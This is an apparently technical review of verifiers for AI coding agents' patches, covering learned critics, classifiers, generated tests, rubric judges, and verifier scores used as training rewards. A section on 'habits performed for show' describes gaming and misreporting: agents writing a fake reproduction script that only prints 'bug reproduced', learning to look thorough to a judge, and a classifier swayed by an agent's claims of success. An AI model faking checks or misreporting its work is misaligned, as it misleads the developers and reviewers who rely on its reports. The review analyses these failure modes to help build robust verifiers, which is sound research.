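The critics trained only on benchmark tests did no better than chance on real outcomes. Wang, Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that passing tests and satisfying users are different things. They may well be right, but the benchmark-trained critic also selected worse than random choice on SWE-bench. It was trained on only 4,238 trajectories, within the range where Shum and colleagues found selection unreliable. A fairer test of transfer would apply a strong benchmark classifier such as SWE-RM to the same real segments. The 1,547 held-out segments also come from only 386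 conversations, so the AUCs are less precise than they would be if the segments were independent.

Better evidence comes from comparing how often work succeeds with and without each of o3's features. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Feature | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
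| Misunderstood the request | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Kept repeating a failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Added unrequested features | −2 | −5 | +4 |
| User asked to undo the work | – | – | −13 |

On benchmarks, careless attempts pass the tests considerably less often than others. In real use, skipping tests makes almost no difference to the recorded outcome, and segments in which the agent repeated itself did slightly better than the rest. Repetition presumably does not help, but it may be more common in long sessions on work that the user is determined to finish. Users can also run the tests that the agent skipped and complete what it left unfinished before the project merges the result. The strongest signal in the table is a user asking for the work to be undone, which is more a judgment of the result than a description of the agent's habits.

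These differences help explain why the features improve selection on SWE-bench more reliably than they improve prediction in real use. The labels for unfinished work and poor debugging predict test failure well, so a critic that has learned them can help predict test results even though most of its training data had no tests.

### Choosing between attempts by two models

On the 148 mixed tasks, the best critic scores 73.8 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for random choice. This gain is 38 percent of what a perfect selector would achieve, and it amounts to about 4.7 percentage points over all 500 tasks.

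Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested selection separately on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A critic trained on survival alone beat random choice by 7.0 points on Sonnet's attempts but fell 8.1 points short of it on Opus's. A critic trained with the features as well beat random choice by 3.9 points on Sonnet's attempts and 2.6 on Opus's. These figures fit their conclusion that the features keep the critic from depending on one model's style. But neither model can have more than 148 mixed tasks, so the critic's gains with the features amount to at most six tasks for Sonnet and four for Opus.

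Both gains are also far below the 14.8 points the same critic gained when choosing among four attempts pooled from both models. The large improvement therefore seems to depend on pooling the two models. If one model succeeds more often, some of the improvement may come from recognizing which model wrote an attempt. The study does not compare the critic with a rule that always submits an attempt by the better model.

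The critic was less useful for choosing training data. Wang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on three sets of 3,673 real segments. Before fine-tuning, the model resolved 46.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks. It resolved 46.2 percent after training on random segments, 47.8 percent after training on the segments the critic scored highest, and 50.4 percent after training on segments whose code had survived in full. The critic-selected set improved on the original model by six tasks, which could easily be chance. The result for surviving code is more promising, but every segment in that set produced a traceable commit, whereas a random segment may contain no code. A random sample of segments with commits would have been a better comparison.

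### The early-stopping figure

A developer can also generate attempts one at a time and submit the first that scores above a threshold. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that their critic, with a threshold of 0.5 and a limit of eight attempts, improves on random choice by 17.7 points while using 1.35 attempts on average. The 83 percent reduction in attempts that they report is relative to generating all eight, whereas random choice requires only one.

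The gain is also doubtful, because the paper defines it only as an improvement over random. By the same measure, the critic trained on benchmark tests gains 12.9 points, although it does worse than random when choosing among eight attempts. The best critic also appears to gain more by looking at one or two attempts than the 15.9 points it gains by comparing all eight. Using a threshold could beat picking the top score if the highest scores are unreliable, but that would be surprising for a critic that selects well.

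The 17.7-point gain may come from comparing results on different sets of tasks. Random choice resolves 57.9 percent of the mixed tasks and 73.2 percent of all 500. If the early-stopping results cover all 500 tasks but the baseline covers only the mixed ones, the best critic resolves 75.6 percent (57.9 + 17.7), which is 2.4 points better than random choice on the full set. The benchmark-trained critic would resolve 70.8 percent, 2.4 points worse than random choice, as expected if it selects badly. The paper does not confirm this explanation, but developers should not count on a gain of 17.7 points until the baseline is clear. OpenHands has turned the critic on automatically for users of its own model service, where it predicts success during a session, and labels the feature highly experimental.

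### Habits performed for show

Good habits can correlate with good results because careful agents have both, so rewarding a habit may make it more common without making agents more careful. On the Django username bug, an agent could write a file called `reproduce_error.py` that prints "bug reproduced" without calling a validator. A keyword count would credit this file, and a judge that sees only the command to run it might too.

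*RigorBench* (2026) scores how agents plan and check their work. One set-up designed for discipline scored 33 percent higher on process, partly because the benchmark rewards the kind of planning that set-up was built to do. Its outcomes were also 30 percent better. But within any one set-up, tasks with better process scores did not have significantly better outcomes. Process scores may therefore distinguish a disciplined system from a careless one without identifying which of a system's attempts worked.

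A low process score can also be unfair. *AgentLens* (2026) merges the passing trajectories for each task into a reference map, scores other attempts against it, and classes between 0.5 and 23.2 percent of passes as lucky, depending on the model. This identifies some agents that stumble onto a fix after long trial and error, but it could also give a low score to an agent that takes a sound but unusual route.

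Huang and colleagues limit how much an agent can gain by only appearing to work well, because they require every trajectory to pass the tests and fine-tune the agent once instead of letting it practise against the judge. Reinforcement learning gives an agent more opportunity to exploit the rubric. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) rewards agents for following a rubric but sets the reward so that any passing attempt beats any failing one, however closely the failing one follows the rubric. The rubric covers which code to change as well as how to work. Their 30-billion-parameter agent resolved 63.5 percent of tasks, compared with 61.1 percent when it trained on test verdicts alone, and used about 10 percent fewer tokens.

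*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives 85 percent of its rubric's weight to how well the agent checks its own work. The judge assesses whether the agent's tests reproduce the problem and would catch a wrong fix. It deducts points when the agent ignores a failure or misreports a result, but not for an error message alone, since errors are a normal part of exploring a codebase. The judge's average score rose to 0.76 during training. The final agent resolved 69.7 percent of tasks, three more tasks than an agent trained on test verdicts, which resolved 69.1 percent. The agent may have learned to check its work properly with little effect on the test results, or it may have learned to look thorough, and the resolve rates cannot show which.

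Some habits can be checked by their effects. A reproduction script is useful if it fails on the old code and succeeds on the patched code, which a developer can check by running it on both. A script that only prints a message would give the same output both times. This check needs a working environment but no hidden tests. When nothing can be run, a judge can at least require the trajectory to include output showing that the bug occurred before the fix and not after it.

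An assessment of the agent's conduct can also be used as advice instead of as part of the reward. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie et al., 2026) trained small critics that read the trajectory every five or ten steps, check it for 12 kinds of error and write a sentence or two of guidance. The critic may point out that the agent is repeating itself or relying on an untested assumption, but it may not dictate commands or code. The agent's weights stay fixed, so it cannot learn to game the critic's assessment. Resolve rates rose by 5.6 to 16.0 points across six agents. Part of this gain may come from reminders to submit when steps are running out, because a quarter of one agent's unaided runs ended without a submission.

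A record of how an agent worked can also help a human reviewer decide what to check. Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance*, propose using trajectories to find the decisions that most need checking, such as an assumption that neither the code nor the tests reveal. They caution that a trajectory alone cannot establish that a decision was justified or that the result is acceptable. When trajectories are used this way, an agent gains little by appearing diligent, because the reviewer still examines the decision itself.

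## Comparing verifiers and combining them with tests

Published AUCs for the same verifier differ widely. Shum and colleagues measured AUCs between 0.718 and 0.776 for the SWE-Gym classifier, while Zeng and colleagues measured 0.610, although both groups used tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Wang, Chen and colleagues, who introduced the OpenHands critic, reported an AUC of 0.62 for it, but Zeng and colleagues measured 0.486, which is about chance.

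The first three columns of figures in the table come from Shum and colleagues, who tested three agents separately. The last two come from Zeng and colleagues.

| Verifier | OpenHands-LM-32B | Flash | Max | Verified sample | Multi-SWE-bench Flash sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym classifier | 0.718 | 0.776 | 0.752 | 0.610 | 0.537 |
| DeepSWE classifier | 0.732 | 0.758 | 0.740 | 0.667 | 0.629 |
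| R2E-Gym classifier | – | – | – | 0.643 | 0.551 |
| OpenHands critic | – | – | – | 0.486 | 0.522 |
| SWE-RM | 0.748 | 0.783 | 0.768 | – | – |
| Dockerless | – | – | – | 0.810 | 0.721 |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. With 250 passing and 250 failing attempts, the AUCs on the Verified sample have a margin of error of about 0.05. The order also changes between columns, with the SWE-Gym classifier scoring higher than DeepSWE's on Flash and Max but lower on the other three.

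The two classifiers that appear in both halves of the table don't give a reliable comparison of SWE-RM and Dockerless either. SWE-RM beats the DeepSWE classifier by 0.025 on Flash, and Dockerless beats the same classifier by 0.143 on the Verified sample, which would imply a lead of 0.118 for Dockerless over SWE-RM. The same calculation with the SWE-Gym classifier gives 0.193. Neither estimate accounts for the reference patch, which Dockerless needs and SWE-RM doesn't.

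### Why the figures differ

Mixing attempts from different agents can lower the AUC of a classifier that ranks each agent's attempts perfectly. Suppose it scores one agent's passing attempts 0.9 and failing attempts 0.7, and another agent's passing attempts 0.6 and failing attempts 0.4. AUC is 1 for each agent alone, but it drops to 0.75 in an equal mixture because the second agent's passing attempts score below the first agent's failing ones.

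Shum and colleagues calculated each AUC on 16,000 attempts by a single agent. Zeng and colleagues used attempts by several models, half run in OpenHands and half in SWE-agent, a different agent program. Wang, Chen and colleagues had developed their critic only on OpenHands attempts, so half of Zeng and colleagues' sample was in a format new to it. The agent program also affects how often a model succeeds. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatically written verifiers, cites a benchmark on which switching between competitive agent programs changed the same model's pass rate by 4.9 to 7.2 points.

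The choice of attempts can also affect AUC. Zeng and colleagues used equal numbers of passing and failing attempts. This balance does not itself change AUC, but creating it may have changed which tasks the attempts came from. A verifier that only recognizes easy tasks can have a high AUC in an ordinary pool, but its AUC is 0.5 in a sample with one passing and one failing attempt at each task. Zeng and colleagues do not describe how they spread the attempts across tasks, so it is unclear whether their sampling lowered the older classifiers' results. It is also unclear whether the critic's figure of 0.62 covers all 500 tasks or only the 148 with mixed results.

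The classifiers are also designed for different inputs. SWE-Gym's classifier takes the trajectory, DeepSWE's and R2E-Gym's take the trajectory followed by the patch, and the OpenHands critic takes tool definitions and a conversation. Zeng and colleagues do not specify which inputs they gave each classifier. If they gave only the patch, as they did with Dockerless and the general-purpose judges, the trained classifiers were at a serious disadvantage.

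Verifiers also differ in how they handle trajectories that exceed their context limits. Only 12.5 percent of the trajectories in Shum and colleagues' context-length experiment fit within the SWE-Gym classifier's limit. If they had given the lowest score to all of Max's attempts over that limit, the classifier's AUC could not have exceeded 0.59, even if every shorter attempt had passed. They measured 0.752, so they presumably shortened long trajectories, left them out or raised the limit, and each choice could give a different AUC. The OpenHands critic keeps the last 64,000 tokens and drops the beginning, which contains the user's request. In real use, this affects at least a tenth of segments.

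Similar names can refer to different critics. Shum and colleagues list an "OpenHands Critic" from April 2025 with a limit of 32,000 tokens, while Zeng and colleagues cite the 2026 critic with 4 billion parameters.

The safest comparisons are within one study that gave every method the same attempts and comparable information. Raghavendra and colleagues come closest to this, since all their methods ranked the same 16 patches per task, the same model wrote the tests, the substitute fix and the rubric, and no method had access to the trajectory. Shum and colleagues also gave every method the same attempts, but SWE-RM had been trained on two of the three agents.

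### How R2E-Gym combines tests with a classifier

Tests and classifiers make different mistakes, so combining them can work better than using either alone. *R2E-Gym* tested this on 26 attempts at each Verified task by its own 32-billion-parameter agent.

A second model of the same size writes the tests. The researchers fine-tuned it on 2,203 trajectories in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet explored a repository and wrote tests for an issue. They ran the model seven times per task, and each run produced a script of about ten tests. They also ran the project's existing tests (regression tests) to catch patches that break something else. A patch gets one point for each generated test it passes, unless another candidate passes more regression tests, in which case it gets 0.

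The classifier has 14 billion parameters and was trained on 5,700 trajectories, half passing and half failing, including some produced by the agent it would judge. Shum and colleagues list its training data as 3,321 trajectories, all produced by Claude, but that is the agent's training set.

The hybrid first discards every patch outside the classifier's top n. For the rest, the score is

hybrid score = generated tests passed + classifier score.

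The classifier's score lies between 0 and 1, so it can break a tie but never outweigh a whole test. Suppose four patches for the Django username bug do equally well on the regression tests. Patch A passes 6 generated tests and has a classifier score of 0.90, B passes 8 and has 0.70, C passes 8 and has 0.55, and D passes all 10 but has 0.10. If n is 3, the hybrid discards D for its low classifier score and picks B, which has a total of 8.70. Without this filter it would pick D, which would be the right choice unless D passes because of a flaw in the tests.

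| Selection method, 26 attempts | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Classifier alone | 42.8% |
| Regression and generated tests, no classifier | 43.7% |
| Classifier and regression tests | 47.4% |
| Full hybrid, with tests from Agentless instead | 48.8% |
| Full hybrid, without the top-n step | 49.8% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |
| Perfect selector | 64.4% |

The hybrid achieves 55 percent of the possible gain over a single attempt, compared with 31 percent for tests and 28 percent for the classifier. More than half of its advantage over the classifier comes from the regression tests, which the project already had. Generated tests add another 3.6 points, or 18 tasks. The top-n step adds six tasks, which could be due to chance.

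Writing more tests may be a better use of compute than sampling more patches. With 16 attempts per task, the hybrid resolved 47.6 percent of tasks. Five more attempts raised this to 48.4 percent, while five more runs of the test writer raised it to 49.3 percent and usually took much less compute. The difference is only four or five tasks, but a later replication by Han and colleagues fits the pattern. With 16 new attempts per task and only one run of the test writer, the same hybrid resolved 46.6 percent.

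### Why generated tests often fail to separate patches

A generated test helps with selection only if good and bad patches get different results on it. The *R2E-Gym* researchers call a test distinguishing if

max Pass(p, t) over incorrect patches ≠ max Pass(p, t) over correct patches,

where Pass(p, t) is 1 if patch p passes test t and 0 if it fails. On most tasks, fewer than 20 percent of the generated tests met this condition.

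Many tests never reproduce the bug. For the Django username bug, a test that submits an ordinary username passes both before and after the fix. Other tests fail even on the reference patch, usually because the test crashes. Crashes are easy to cause in a project like Django, where a standalone script may have to configure the framework, define a data model and create database tables before it can check anything. The researchers gave their test writer a worked Django example to copy, which improved the tests on about 2 percent of tasks.

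The measure is stricter than it looks, because one wrong patch that passes disqualifies a test. A test that has an independent 80 percent chance of catching each wrong patch will catch every one of ten wrong patches only 11 percent of the time. It would rarely count as distinguishing, although it usually removes most of the bad candidates. The measure does show how often at least one wrong patch passes and ties with the correct ones, and why this happens more often as a developer samples more patches.

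The researchers call a test toxic if some incorrect patch passes it and every correct patch fails it, which could happen if the test required an error message that the issue didn't mention. Toxic tests are rare overall but make up as much as 10 percent of the tests on some tasks.

A developer can find some of these faults without a reference patch by running each test on the unfixed code. A test that passes there does not reproduce the bug, though it may still catch a patch that breaks something else. A test that every candidate fails is harmless because it does not change the ranking. Toxic tests are the hardest to find because a developer cannot distinguish them from good tests without knowing which patches are correct.

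### How much the classifier relies on the agent's reasoning

To find out what their classifier uses, the *R2E-Gym* researchers trained versions of it with parts of the input missing.

| Classifier input | Accuracy | Best of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Trajectory without the agent's reasoning | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

They conclude that the classifier relies heavily on the agent's stated reasoning. If the middle row leaves out only the reasoning, as it appears to, the table gives weaker support for this. Removing the reasoning lowers the score by 1.4 points, or seven tasks, and removing the commands and their output too lowers it by another 3.8. Most of the trajectory's benefit would then come from the commands and their output.

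Their other evidence is a failed attempt at a SymPy task, which the classifier approved with its highest attention weights on the agent's claims of success. These weights suggest that the classifier may have used the claims, but do not prove that the claims changed its score. The agent's own test script had also printed "SUCCESS", so the classifier had some apparent evidence besides the claims.

### Later hybrids

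Together AI used the same design for DeepSWE. Han and colleagues then tried four classifiers in this design while keeping each agent's attempts and tests fixed, which isolates the classifier's effect. The table gives the share of tasks resolved with 16 attempts.

| Classifier in the hybrid | DeepSWE agent | R2E-Gym agent | Code World Model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 59.3% | 49.7% | 54.2% |
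| DeepSWE, matching-pairs version | 58.8% | 48.4% | 53.1% |
| AgentPRM | 59.8% | 46.6% | 53.3% |
| R2E-Gym | 58.0% | 46.6% | 53.5% |

No classifier is best on every agent, and R2E-Gym's classifier tied for last on the agent it was made for. Replacing it with DeepSWE's classifier raised the result by 3.1 points, or about 16 tasks. Most of the other gaps are too small to interpret. For the agent in the last column, Han and colleagues retrained all four classifiers on a smaller Llama model, so that column compares training methods rather than the released models.

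As reported in the paper that introduces it, the LatentSift filter matches or improves on each agent's usual hybrid. On the R2E-Gym agent, however, it reached 47.7 percent, two points less than the hybrid with DeepSWE's classifier.

On the DeepSWE agent, the hybrid used about 1,035,000 tokens per task to verify 16 attempts, and about four-fifths of those went to the classifier. Adding generated tests to a classifier therefore increases token use by only about a quarter. Providing a working environment to run the tests is the larger burden.

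Rubrics can replace the classifier in a combination with tests. In a small experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues combined rubric scores with generated tests by simple aggregation, and the combination selected patches better than either method alone. They leave more elaborate combinations to future work. By their estimates, using both on 16 patches would cost about $0.81 per task. The two methods complement each other because even a basic test exposes a patch that Python cannot load, a failure that Gerek and colleagues' rubric judge missed, while a rubric can rank patches that pass the same tests.

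### Choosing by what is available

| Available | First choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for this issue and a working environment | Run the tests, then rank the passing patches with a rubric | Weak or narrow tests |
| A working environment and the project's older tests | Older tests, then generated tests, with a classifier or rubric to break ties | Tests that don't separate patches |
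| A reference patch but no working environment | Dockerless, or a strong model that must trace the code | Works only on bugs already fixed |
| Only the issue and the repository | A rubric by a strong model, or a side-by-side comparison of several patches | The judge may guess about code it cannot see |

Where good tests exist, they should take priority over rubrics and reward models. Xu and colleagues built a verifier for issues without tests, but they do not regard it as a replacement for high-quality tests. A rubric is still useful for ranking patches that pass the tests. If every patch fails, a developer should check whether the tests require something the issue does not mention.

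A developer with an open bug usually has only the project's older tests. Combining them with a classifier takes the least compute, and R2E-Gym reached 47.4 percent this way without any new tests. Generated tests are worth adding when the candidates tie, particularly if the developer can run the test writer several times.

For grading attempts at past issues that have a reference patch, Dockerless is the strongest published option that needs no test code. If test code exists but cannot run, the judge should be given both the test code and the reference patch. Ugare and Chandra's tracing template reached 93 percent accuracy with both.

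When only an issue and a repository are available, rubrics have the best controlled results. They scored 54.2 percent on one agent's patches, compared with 39.6 percent for random choice. A syntax check should come before the rubric. A classifier trained on the same agent and agent program is a sensible alternative. When there are many candidates, a tournament is another option. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* describes one that summarizes each attempt, compares the summaries in small groups and repeats the process with the winners. With a single patch there is nothing to compare, and none of these verifiers is accurate enough to replace human review.

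### Checking the choice on local tasks

Because published figures transfer poorly, a developer should test a verifier on their own agent's work before relying on it. The sample should come from repositories where tests run and include several attempts per task, made with the agent and agent program the developer will use. Someone should also read a few of the tests, since errors in their verdicts limit how accurate a verifier can appear.

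Developers can start with a quick check of the verifier on patches whose correctness is already known. *Veritas* notes that researchers check generated tests this way, and the method works equally well for a judge that reads patches. The judge should accept the reference patch and reject both an empty patch and a reference patch with one necessary part removed, such as a fix for the username bug that corrects only one of the two classes. For a verifier that reads trajectories, the developer should count how many trajectories exceed its input limit and look at what the software cuts off.

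The main check of a verifier compares its best-of-K selection with random choice and a perfect selector. It should also include simple baselines, such as picking the attempt with the fewest steps or always submitting the better model's patch, because a verifier that can't beat them is not worth running.

The number of tasks needed depends on how many are mixed, meaning that some attempts at the task succeed and others fail. Suppose random choice succeeds on 50 percent of mixed tasks and the verifier on 65 percent. A developer needs about 80 mixed tasks for a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95 percent level. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' data, 30 percent of tasks were mixed, so the developer would need about 270 tasks in all. At Xu and colleagues' estimate of seven minutes each, preparing them would take about 31 hours. A developer can detect a verifier that does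 not work at all with a much smaller sample.

A developer who plans to use a score threshold to accept or reject patches should choose the threshold on one part of the sample and measure precision on the rest, keeping all attempts at a task in the same part. If 80 of 100 accepted patches pass, precision is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

Repositories with working tests may be better organized than the untested ones, where the developer needs the verifier most. The last step is therefore to have people review some accepted patches from the untested repositories. If 5 of 50 are wrong, the true error rate among accepted patches is probably between 3 and 22 percent. That range is wide, but it comes from the code the developer will use the verifier on.

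## Using a verifier's score as the training reward

Selecting a patch depends only on which attempt scores highest, but training an agent uses the score of every attempt. Most of the studies below use GRPO or a close variant. GRPO centres and scales rewards within a group of attempts at the same issue, then applies the resulting weight, A_i, to every action in attempt i. A pointless search in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the edit that fixed the bug.

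The algorithm also limits how far one update can go. For each token in attempt i, it maximizes

min(ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.27) · A_i),

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the agent wrote it, and clip keeps ρ between the two bounds. The bounds here are the ones Zeng and colleagues used to train with Dockerless. Once a favoured token has become 27 percent more likely, raising its probability further brings no gain. Shum and colleagues used a variant called GSPO, which applies the limit to the average change over a whole attempt.

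### SWE-RM's combined reward

Shum and colleagues add the score s from their classifier, SWE-RM, to a fixed amount that depends on how the attempt ended.

| Outcome | Reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | 1 + s | 1 to 2 |
| The agent finishes but the patch fails | s | 0 to 1 |
| The agent does not finish | s − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

A passing attempt never gets a lower reward than a failing one. However, an unfinished attempt can get a higher reward than a finished attempt that fails, since a score of 0.9 gives the unfinished attempt a reward of 0.4.

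The score's effect depends on how many attempts in the group pass. The next table shows three invented groups of four finished attempts, with passing attempts marked P.

| Scores | Weights from tests alone | Weights from the combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1.60, 0, −0.53, −1.07 |
| 0.7 P, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.68, −0.17, −0.67, −0.84 |
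| 0.9 P, 0.9 P, 0.2 P, 0.8 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.95, +0.95, −0.53, −1.38 |

In the first group every attempt fails, so tests alone provide no training signal and the learned score determines the entire update. In the second group the passing attempt gets about the same weight with or without the learned score, which only changes how strongly training discourages each failure. In the third group one passing patch scores well below the other two, so training discourages it even though it passed. This is useful if the patch passed only because the tests were weak, but harmful if the classifier misjudged it.

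Groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard issues. Shum and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per issue. An agent with a 5 percent chance of solving an issue on each attempt would fail all 16 attempts 44 percent of the time, and an agent with a 20 percent chance would do so 3 percent of the time. The researchers removed issues that were too easy or too hard, which makes these groups rarer.

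It is unclear how well SWE-RM ranks failed attempts against each other, because its training labels were only pass or fail and its AUC does not measure how it orders two failures. A failed attempt with a high score may be close to a working fix, or it may contain a mistake that is hard to see. In the second case, training on the score makes such mistakes more common.

### What the combined reward gained

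Shum and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B for about 100 steps in each run, changing only the reward between runs. The table gives the share of tasks resolved on SWE-bench Verified and four other benchmarks.

| Reward | Verified | Live (Lite) | Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 54.8% | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
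| Tests alone | 51.8% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| SWE-RM's score alone | – | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Poorly calibrated model's score | – | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

On Verified, the agent trained on SWE-RM's score alone improved quickly at first but ended up weaker than the agent trained on the combined reward. Shum and colleagues attribute the fast start to the graded signal and the weak finish to errors in the scores. The agent trained on tests alone improved slowly and levelled off early. On the other four benchmarks, the score alone did about as well as tests alone, which is better than one might expect from a classifier with an AUC below 0.8.

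The combined reward's 3.0-point lead over tests alone on Verified amounts to 15 tasks. If the two agents had different outcomes on 100 tasks, the 95 percent margin of error on that lead would be about 4 points, before counting variation between training runs. The combined reward also came first on all four other benchmarks, beating tests alone by 1.5 to 2.5 points. This makes it more likely that the agent trained with the combined reward really is better than the one trained with tests alone. It is weaker evidence that the reward caused the difference, because all five comparisons involve the same two trained agents.

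The learned score may also not account for all of the improvement, because the combined reward subtracts half a point when an agent does not finish, whereas Shum and colleagues describe the test reward as a plain 0 or 1. Song and colleagues found that unfinished attempts can ruin training that uses only tests. Early in their training, the agent sometimes kept writing and revising its own tests without submitting a patch. These attempts earned nothing even when they made progress, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. They fixed this by making sure every attempt produced a submission and by adjusting the reward according to why the attempt stopped. A run with the half-point penalty and no learned score would show how much SWE-RM itself contributed.

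### Verifiers A and B

Before building SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues compared two smaller trial verifiers. Verifier A improved best-of-K selection by 4.7 points and verifier B by 4.5, too small a difference to favor either. But when the verifiers' scores were used as the training reward, the agent trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

Shum and colleagues attribute the collapse to two weaknesses in B that selection did not reveal. Its AUC was 0.095 lower than A's, and its calibration error was about three times as high. They also plotted the scores for 32 attempts at each of eight randomly chosen tasks. A mostly gave high scores to passing attempts and low scores to failing ones, while B gave some passing attempts very low scores and some failing attempts high ones.

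Both weaknesses could matter, but the experiment cannot separate their effects because A and B also had different training data. The table adds the poorly calibrated model from the later experiment.

| Verifier | Examples | Passing : failing | Agents | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 2:1 | Several | Several datasets |
| B | 20,000 | 1:4 | Claude only | SWE-rebench only |
| Poorly calibrated model | 5,000 | 1:2 | Claude only | SWE-rebench only |

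B learned only from Claude's attempts but had to score attempts by a Qwen model whose behaviour changed throughout training. A had seen a wider range of agents and may have coped better. Separate experiments by Shum and colleagues suggest that the 1:4 ratio and the use of Claude's attempts alone would together lower AUC by about 0.04, less than half of the gap between A and B, and that using only SWE-rebench would not lower it. Something else about B may have gone wrong, or the effects may be larger in combination.

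Training with the poorly calibrated model gave scores on the four other benchmarks that were around half to two-thirds of those with SWE-RM alone. This shows that a bad reward model can do a lot of damage, but not that poor calibration caused it, since the model also had a lower AUC than SWE-RM and a much smaller training set.

### Does poor calibration cause the collapse?

A verifier can score every attempt too low without changing what the agent learns, if training weights each attempt by its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one verifier gives four attempts their true chances of success, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which is too low by 0.25 on average. The first group has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.224, and the second has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.112. The weights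 are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 in both cases.

More generally, if r′ = a + b·r for every attempt in a group, with b above 0, then

(r′_i − r̄′) / σ′ = b(r_i − r̄) / bσ = (r_i − r̄) / σ.

Neither a nor b affects the result. A developer could halve all of verifier A's scores, ruining its calibration, and training on those scores alone would work just as well.

Shum and colleagues do give a theoretical argument that calibration matters, but it concerns a simpler training method that multiplies each attempt's update by its raw score:

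update = E[ r(τ) · ∇ log π(τ) ],

where τ is a trajectory and π(τ) is the probability that the agent produces it. If 70 percent of the attempts with a score of 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other score, they conclude that the update equals on average the one that perfect knowledge of correctness would give. They then write that the analysis extends easily to GRPO and GSPO. Their own training formula, however, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes the simplest kinds of calibration error.

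Calibration errors other than a simple shift or stretch do change the weights, though perhaps not by much. If half of the attempts that B later scored had passed, its 1:4 training ratio would have divided its odds by four, turning scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 into roughly 0.50, 0.27, 0.14 and 0.06. The weights would then be +1.54, +0.17, −0.61 and −1.11. The weight rises somewhat for the best attempt and falls for the second-best, but the signs and order of the weights stay the same.

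Ranking errors are much more harmful, because they can encourage a wrong attempt and discourage a correct one. A group of 16 attempts with eight passes has 64 pairs of a passing and a failing attempt. If the 0.095 AUC gap also holds within tasks, B would put about six more of these pairs in the wrong order than A. The overlapping scores on the eight plotted tasks suggest that this happened. Poor ranking is therefore the more likely explanation, with calibration error mainly a sign that the verifier was poor in other ways.

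Calibration still matters in the combined reward, because the extra point for passing has a fixed size. If all of a verifier's scores fall between 0 and 0.1, they have little effect in a group with both passes and failures, where the tests dominate, but their full effect in a group where every attempt fails.

A single collapse is also weak evidence about a verifier, because training can collapse for unrelated reasons. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes repeated collapses while training a released coding model. The developers first blamed their training algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. They then checked a sample of early trajectories and found that about 16 percent contained a fault in the sandbox, the container where the agent works. One kind of fault gave the tests the wrong settings and reversed the reward on 6 to 7 percent of samples. After repairs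 cut the overall fault rate to below 2 percent, collapses became about ten times rarer.

### Centring without scaling

Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation to avoid magnifying trivial differences. Suppose eight patches are all correct, and a style judge gives four of them 0.50 and the other four 0.51. With the division, the weights are −1 and +1, the same as for four failures and four passes. If the algorithm only subtracts the average, the weights are −0.005 and +0.005, and the group has almost no effect on training.

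For this reason, the developers of Cursor's coding model do not divide by the standard deviation, as they explain in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Xu and colleagues also left out the division when training their agent, and compared each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts in its group.

Without the division, the scale of a verifier's scores matters again. Halving the scores for one issue would halve the size of the update from that issue without changing its direction. Adding a constant to every score in the group still has no effect. Yao and colleagues prove that a verifier gives the ideal update if its score equals the attempt's true chance of success plus any constant shared by the group. A verifier can therefore score easy issues too high and hard ones too low without harming training, as long as its error is the same for every attempt at a given issue.

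Yao and colleagues also guard against noise by having their judge first decide whether the attempts in a group differ in any way that matters. If the attempts do not, or if their rubric scores are too close together, the developer discards the group and samples another. This loses some training data but avoids learning from meaningless differences.

### Training with Dockerless

Zeng and colleagues used the Dockerless verifier's score as the reward for training a 9-billion-parameter agent, which they had already fine-tuned on trajectories chosen by the verifier. They sampled eight attempts per issue, averaged two independent scorings of each patch and trained for 50 steps. For comparison, they trained two more agents from the same starting point, one using the DeepSWE classifier's score as the reward and the other using real test results.

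| Reward | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE classifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

On Verified, training with Dockerless as the reward raised the agent's score by 1.4 points, or seven tasks, and training with real tests raised it by 1.8 points. The difference is 0.4 points, or two tasks, and each score has a sampling error of about 2.2 points. When even the best available reward improves an agent this little, a much weaker reward can produce a similar score. A longer training run, or an agent with more room to improve, would allow a better comparison.

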